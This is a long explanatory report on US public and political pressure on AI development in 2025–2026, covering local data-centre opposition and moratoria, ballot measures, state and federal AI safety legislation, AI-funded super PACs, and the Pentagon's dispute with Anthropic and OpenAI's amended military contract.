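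The number of opposition groups more than doubled in three months and then barely changed. Some of the increase may reflect a wider search, because Data Center Watch includes small groups that organise on social media and groups that oppose power plants or transmission lines. It warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since projects also wait for electricity, equipment and regulators.

The news site Heatmap, which counted only cancellations, found that developers cancelled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition. Understanding AI puts the spending on those projects at more than $50 billion, about a third of Data Center Watch's total for the year. Around 40% of the projects that met local opposition were cancelled.

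### State and local moratoria

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature passed a bill, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that she objected because the bill would have stopped a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

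New York's legislature passed its own bill on 4 June 2026. The bill would stop state permits for a year for data centres using more than 20 megawatts, according to a briefing by the North Dakota Legislature. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July. Her order also lasts up to a year, but it applies only above 50 megawatts and exempts hospitals, research centres, educational institutions and projects that already have permits. Her office said she might still sign the bill, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*.

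Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the affected projects at $10 billion. That is small by the industry's standards, and New York had not attracted the largest data centres anyway. The order is also meant to lead to conditions on data centres, since regulators are using the year to write environmental rules and rules on how data centres supply their own power.

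A pause in Texas could matter much more, because the state had more of the projects likely to start in summer 2026 than any other, in a count by Industrial Info Resources, a firm that tracks construction. Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its grid that summer until its grid operator completed an audit, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, by the law firm McGuireWoods.

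Legislators in at least 15 states have proposed moratoria, mostly without success, but more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions by August 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most of the local moratoria as temporary pauses while officials write standards. Even so, developers now face many different sets of rules.

Some places have paused data centre construction before anyone proposed to build there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium until 2031 because its water supply was limited. The city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. If more neighbouring communities do the same, a developer refused in one town will have fewer other places to build.

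### The votes of 3 November 2026

On midterm election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The side that wanted limits won 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

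Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Ballotpedia also counts the defeat of a proposal that favoured developers as a vote for limits, which is presumably how the side that wanted limits won the other 13 contests.

The advocacy outlet More Perfect Union published a different tally, 44 of 47, in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). Its figures are inconsistent, because it reported in the same article that all but one measure passed, with eight still being counted. The larger total may include votes from earlier in the year. Ballotpedia had recorded four by 11 August, all favouring limits. Adding those to the November results gives 44 wins out of 45, which matches the outlet's number of wins but leaves two contests unexplained.

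Trackers also define the measures differently. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the ballot question is about data centres, so Harwood's broader rule might not qualify. Ballotpedia's 40 of 41 is the safer figure because it covers a single day and identifies the exception. By either count, the side favouring limits won more than 90% of contests.

Slade and colleagues calculate that 77% of 265,967 votes favoured restricting data centres. In Ohio, all ten of the city and village charter amendments that campaigners supported passed. One of the campaign's founders told Ruddock (2026), in an interview for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that five of the Ohio places that voted for limits did so by around 70% or more.

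These results don't show how the whole country would vote. The average measure drew fewer than 6,000 votes, and such questions tend to reach the ballot where residents are already worried. But national polls also find a majority against new data centres.

The measures differ greatly in force. A complete ban blocks data centres within a town's borders, while an advisory question, like the several in Illinois, only records voters' opinion. Four Ohio communities, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites use a gigawatt, 40 times as much, so these limits rule out facilities for training frontier AI but still allow small data centres.

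### How much compute the campaigns have stopped

Data Center Watch's summaries give the value of projects in dollars, not their capacity in watts, but two of its early cases can be used to convert roughly between them. The Henrico County proposal and another in Powhatan County, Virginia, both came to $10 million per megawatt. At that price, the $198 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 would have provided about 20 gigawatts. If the values include AI chips, the cost per megawatt could be four or five times as high, and the total would be 4 or 5 gigawatts.

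Developers may still build most of that capacity. In the first report, blocked projects made up 28% of the total value. If the same share applied in the first half of 2026, campaigners stopped between 1 and 6 gigawatts. The 28% depends heavily on the single Arizona project.

For comparison, the main American markets had 10.9 gigawatts of total capacity by mid-2026, including capacity built in earlier years, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026). The figure covers only the rental market, so it leaves out many of the data centres that technology companies build for themselves. Developers had planned to complete 16 gigawatts in 2026, according to research by Sightline Climate in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026).

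Projects worth $68 billion were blocked or delayed between April and June 2026, almost as much as the $74 billion that Industrial Info Resources expected to start in the following quarter, across 42 projects. But the company's *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* lists $2.48 trillion of planned starts through 2028. The projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 equal about 8% of that.

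Neither comparison directly measures the loss of compute. Developers propose more data centres than they will build, so a town may refuse a project that would have failed anyway. Many projects also face other delays. In February 2026 Sightline estimated that 30% to 50% of that year's projects would be late, citing shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. A six-month moratorium adds little delay if the project would have spent those months waiting for a grid connection.

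Construction has grown despite the opposition. *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reported in February that construction had fallen for the first time since 2020, but by August CBRE was reporting record construction, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant. *The data center era that's reshaping America* (Axios, 2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle planned to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, 67% more than the year before.

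This growth does not prove that the campaigns have failed. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so a refusal in 2026 would mainly reduce the compute available in 2027 and 2028. Companies could not easily replace a large site by renting elsewhere, because so little capacity is vacant.

Developers can often move a project, though. Tract withdrew its $14 billion Arizona proposal in May 2024, then announced a similar project nearby in August, this time with the mayor's support. In North Carolina, a developer withdrew from Matthews and proposed a data centre about a hundred miles north in Stokes County. Understanding AI treats this as relocation, but one of its readers pointed out that the second site was 15 times as large, so it may have been a separate plan.

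Projects can also move between states. Northern Virginia has long been the centre of the industry and of the opposition to it, but by mid-2026 Atlanta had more data centres under construction. Protest could explain that shift, but so could cheaper or more available power. Mansoor (2026) reported in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised moratoria. If they keep those promises, three of the most attractive alternatives to Virginia would close to new projects at the same time.

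Companies may then build more abroad. OpenAI has announced a gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates, although nothing suggests that American protests were the reason. Building abroad would slow a company less than being refused everywhere, and it would put the compute beyond the reach of American councils and voters.

Local campaigns have probably raised costs and delayed some capacity by months, but there is no good evidence yet that they have slowed frontier AI. A company short of compute could cut services to customers before it cut training. New York's order exempts projects with permits, and rules like that favour companies that already have large sites over rivals still looking for one.

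### Neighbours and pause campaigners

Residents mostly object to how a data centre would affect the area. In the November votes, they were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Noise is another common complaint.

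Some of these complaints are better founded than others. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Press reports mention water more often than any other reason for opposition, and almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township raised it. Understanding AI argues that the fear is exaggerated because farms and factories use much more water. But that comparison is national, and a data centre could still strain the supply in a county with limited water.

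A company can meet most of these objections without slowing its AI research. It can pay for its own power, reuse its cooling water and build further from homes, then train the same model. People who want to pause frontier AI would still object, because they want less training, or at least proof that it is safe.

The AI safety movement still has practical reasons to ally with data centre campaigns. The movement is small, while the campaigns attract large crowds from both parties. Data Center Watch found that 55% of officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Some residents also worry about where AI is heading, which fits the AI Policy Institute's findings.

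In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a law that could unite the two groups. It would ban data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Residents would get a reprieve, and campaigners for AI safety, workers or children would gain leverage over what that legislation contained. Speakers at the San Francisco march that month were delighted to have Sanders on their side. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, said the proposal addressed a "real concern" but did not endorse it.

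Sceptics doubt that such an alliance would last. Residents may lose interest once they stop the project near them, and factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres face almost no opposition. Some people on the left also see extinction warnings as advertising for AI companies. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk alienated part of the labour movement. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could destroy humanity, complained after the joint London protest in February 2026 that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and generically hostile to big technology companies.

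Residents and pause campaigners can most easily work together on stopping construction, because both want that now. They would probably disagree about when to let it resume. A law that protected household electricity bills might satisfy many residents, but pause campaigners would still want limits on AI training.

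## Elections and legislation

A town council can refuse a new data centre, but only a state or national law can control what a company trains in the data centres it already has. AI safety campaigners have helped win such laws in California and New York, though only after giving up the strongest provisions. By December 2026, they had also helped block attempts in Congress to override state laws, but had not won a federal law.

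### What California and New York enacted

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no known model had then crossed. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. They would later have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

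The pressure for SB 1047 came more from organised groups than from crowds. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and the youth group Encode Justice. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

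In August 2024, Wiener dropped from his bill a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to the largest models even in harmless uses, but not to smaller models in dangerous ones.

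Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener built SB 53 on their report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risks and disclose serious incidents, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. By then Wiener had removed a requirement for outside audits.

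New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision later in the process. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former software engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, after Hochul's changes |
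|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

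On the scale of halt, delay, condition and statement, both laws are mild conditions. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The new laws stop them from quietly abandoning the practice, and bind their competitors too. But a fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 covers, far too little to change a decision to race. The laws probably help campaigners mainly by providing information, since voters and courts can't respond to incidents that nobody reported. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal proposal.

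### The attempts to override state laws

Preemption is the use of a national law or order to override state or local rules. Many technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. They could also undo what campaigners had won in several states by winning one vote in Congress.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. State officials of both parties objected, along with child safety groups and musicians who feared losing protection against AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin was wider than the actual opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal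 once the ban was certain to fail.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' laws stood unless a court or Congress set them aside. In March 2026 House Democrats introduced a bill to cancel the order. It attracted 35 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans, according to AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026). Republicans had voted against preemption when other legislators proposed it, but they were much less willing to oppose Trump's order directly.

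The same month, the White House published its own plan for AI legislation. Republicans could not agree on how it should treat copyright or children's safety online (Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026)). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would have set federal rules for frontier developers and barred states from regulating AI model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

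Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, wrote to ask Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that some of them feared the bill could weaken state privacy laws as well as rules on frontier models.

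In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill (Capitol Releases). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

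Public pressure has been more effective at protecting state laws than at producing a federal one. By December 2026, Congress had not passed any bill to preempt state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, although a federal standard has become more likely.

### Two networks of AI money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

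The money came mainly from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and is heavily backed by Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

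Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, and Fortune (2026) puts it at $27 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

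Leading the Future therefore removed the sponsor of a law it disliked but didn't gain an ally. Public First lost despite outspending it by almost two to one. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The spending may also have frightened other legislators away from sponsoring AI bills, but election results can't show whether it did.

Both networks had strong records elsewhere. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost. Public First had won every primary it entered except Bores's. But a committee can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win.

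The networks became more cautious as the general election approached. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleged this broke disclosure rules. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

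The largest bet on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the estimate, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about promoting data centres than about the cost of living. Andrews won in a state that usually elects Republicans.

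*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. This is stronger evidence about cryptocurrency than about AI, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single race, the Ohio Senate contest.

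### Did support for AI cost Republicans their seats?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that lawmakers who favoured AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The morning after the election, it counted 15 defeated House Republicans, 13 of whom were boosters.

The figure of 13 out of 15 would be striking only if boosters were much less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek's article does not give the boosters' share of all House Republicans. The table shows how the likelihood of such a figure varies with that share, assuming that members' views on AI had no effect on whether they lost and that each defeat was independent of the others.

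| Boosters among all House Republicans | Expected number among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 82% |

Newsweek's result would be hard to explain by chance if 60% of House Republicans were boosters, but unremarkable if 80% were. Republicans averaged 3.64 on the scale for data centres and Democrats 1.97, so a high share of boosters among Republicans is plausible. The Washington news site NOTUS also found that members' views on AI followed party lines. Being a booster may therefore have been little more than a sign of being a Republican, in a year when voters were voting Republicans out.

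The swing against Republicans was broad. Democrats won both chambers, and a letter published by Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) mentions victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where they had not won a Senate race in decades. In Kansas, AI groups had spent only $81,000. A fair test would compare AI boosters with other Republicans in equally marginal seats, because members in safe seats were likely to survive whatever their views on AI.

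Other candidates' results also seem to have depended more on party than on AI policy. Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, notes that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether their money came from Leading the Future or from its pro-regulation rival. Citation Needed, White's site, lists candidates who received money directly from AI companies and executives but no help from AI super PACs. Of the 14 who reached a general election that had been decided, only three lost, all Republicans in seats that forecasters rated as toss-ups or as favouring Democrats. The Democrats all won, including the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

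There is some evidence on the other side. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll asked about AI directly, though, and Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail. But Newsweek reports that Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, well above the AI super PACs' entire budget, presumably because they thought the message worked.

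AI probably helped the Democrats a little, mainly because voters were angry about electricity bills and tax breaks. The same anger decided many of the local ballot measures on data centres. But nobody has separated AI's effect on the vote from the general swing, and the winners can learn little from votes cast over electricity bills about how fast companies should train frontier models.

### Bills to stop, test or switch off AI

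In the weeks before the election, legislators had several AI bills to choose from. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced the most far-reaching one that September. It would ban superintelligence and systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it. The bill directs the department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

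Some in the technology industry objected to this unilateral pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of human control. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. The senators cited the summer's hacking by AI agents when they pressed for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

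Two other bills would require a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to leave control of the switch with the company, while Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company in a race has a reason to delay using its own switch, so Kennedy's version would do little to change its incentives. He planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which is fast but allows any single senator to object. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

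None of these bills had become law by December 2026. They all expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Why majorities in polls have not produced a law

In September 2026 most Americans told pollsters they wanted a slower race, and Musk joined Amodei and Altman in calling for one. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation in this way (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Congress still went home without holding a vote.

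House Speaker Mike Johnson, not a national majority, decides which bills reach the House floor. He said that companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but the House was due to stay away until after the election. Most bills then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Trump, who could veto any bill that passed, called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

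Trump and Johnson also offered a substitute, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which leaders of AI companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's reporting. The accord was a statement that let the White House show concern without giving any regulator new powers.

People who want regulation also disagree about what it should be. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey mostly preferred safety standards to a ban, but legislators who accept the need for standards disagree about preemption, which would let federal law override state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who wants independent testing, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the preemption clause had made the Obernolte–Trahan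 bill unpopular with some safety advocates. For them, keeping California's law without passing a federal one could be better than a weak national rule. Companies that mainly want a single set of rules have little reason to support a federal law without preemption.

Solender points out that recent bipartisan laws have tended to follow crises, such as the Covid pandemic. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were evidently not alarming enough to make Congress act, or came too close to an election.

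### The new Congress, and Britain's missing bill

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor. Senator Chris Van Hollen campaigned to lead the Senate Democrats and promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). John Hickenlooper asked the candidates to consider a special committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. Chuck Schumer, the leader Van Hollen had challenged, announced the party's new leadership team on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). Hickok and Rotenberg fault Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work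 on AI in private in 2023, when he last had a majority.

Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Smith interprets the drop partly as a response to the new Congress, but investors may be overestimating what Congress can do. Hickenlooper thought the Democrats could have as many as 56 senators. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to pass most bills. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. A law that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Democrats attach it to something he needs. Requirements for audits and incident reports, which some Republicans already support, are more likely to pass than a pause.

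In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, and Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in July 2024. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that month. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of respondents said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. But ministers repeatedly postponed the bill and had not published one by the end of 2025.

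The British government wanted investment from American AI companies, and press reports attributed part of the delay to its wish to stay close to the Trump administration. No British party was likely to lose many seats over the broken promise. So removing the Senate's 60-vote rule or the president's veto would not guarantee an American law either. Leaders with the votes to regulate AI can still decide that losing investment or straining relations with an ally would be worse for them than disappointing a majority that isn't voting on the issue.

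## Pressure on AI companies from customers, staff and protesters

A company can yield to public pressure much faster than a legislature can. In early 2026 OpenAI amended a military contract three days after announcing it, while customers deleted its app and its own researchers publicly criticised the deal. The amendment restricted surveillance but did not affect how fast anyone built AI. Companies have mostly responded to requests to slow down with sympathetic remarks.

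### The Pentagon and Anthropic, day by day

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual rules for them, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. It kept two red lines, or uses it would not allow whatever the customer offered: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later ruled on the dispute, noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

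In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The two sides exchanged drafts all winter. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods.

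On 26 February Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but considered current AI too unreliable to control them. He objected more fundamentally to mass surveillance. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. The law allowed this, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

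On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, although Sam Altman had said earlier that week that he supported Anthropic's position.

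OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February and amended it on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision against Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Anthropic also received the letter confirming its designation on 4 March.

The letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out on 5 March that the letter covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, not contractors' other uses of Claude. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

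Hegseth mainly complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael said the company had suggested officials could call it for permission to cross a red line, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei denied seeking any part in operational decisions. Altman also worried about companies acting as if they had more power than the government. This is a serious objection, since voters cannot remove a chief executive. But a supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose doesn't prevent an elected government from buying elsewhere, as the Pentagon did the same day.

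### How many customers left

The most quoted figure for the consumer revolt is a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls, measured by the market research firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that nearly four times as many people in the US removed the app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before.

Lee contrasts this with an average rise of 9% a day over the previous 30 days. That baseline is also a day-to-day change, not a normal number of uninstalls, and averaging such changes can mislead. If uninstalls double one day and halve the next, the average daily change is a rise of 25%, even though uninstalls are back where they started. The four-day average in the table is a better guide.

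| Measure, United States | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average, 28 February – 3 March | Up 200% | The previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews, 28 February | Up 775% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, around 1 March | Down 2% | The previous week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% | The day before |

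Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so these figures don't show how many people left. The small fall in daily users suggests that those who left were a small share of the total. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Claude climbed to first place in Apple's American app store, from 124th in late January, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

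The revolt therefore threatened OpenAI's reputation more than its immediate revenue. Like other boycotts of a single AI company, it also rewarded a rival.

OpenAI's employees were protesting at the same time. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic before OpenAI made its Pentagon deal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that the safety researcher Leo Gao called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it.

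*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff on the Monday that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* on the amendment adds that he had approached Michael to rework the contract. Altman's remarks are better evidence of influence than timing alone, because he made the decision. But they don't show how much of that influence came from customers, employees or outside critics, who all objected over the same weekend.

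The Pentagon also had little reason to resist the added wording. It denied any wish to spy on Americans, and one official told Axios that the wording proved the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. But limits on the use of bought data had reportedly been a major obstacle in the talks with Anthropic. So on Monday the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic on Friday. This may be because OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", or because officials had come to dislike Anthropic.

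### What the amended contract forbids

The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". That wording could permit monitoring with some constraints, and it left open the argument that location records sold by data brokers are not private.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the two sentences added to the agreement on 2 March. The first cites the Fourth Amendment and two surveillance laws, and forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's agreement that this rules out deliberate tracking of such people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

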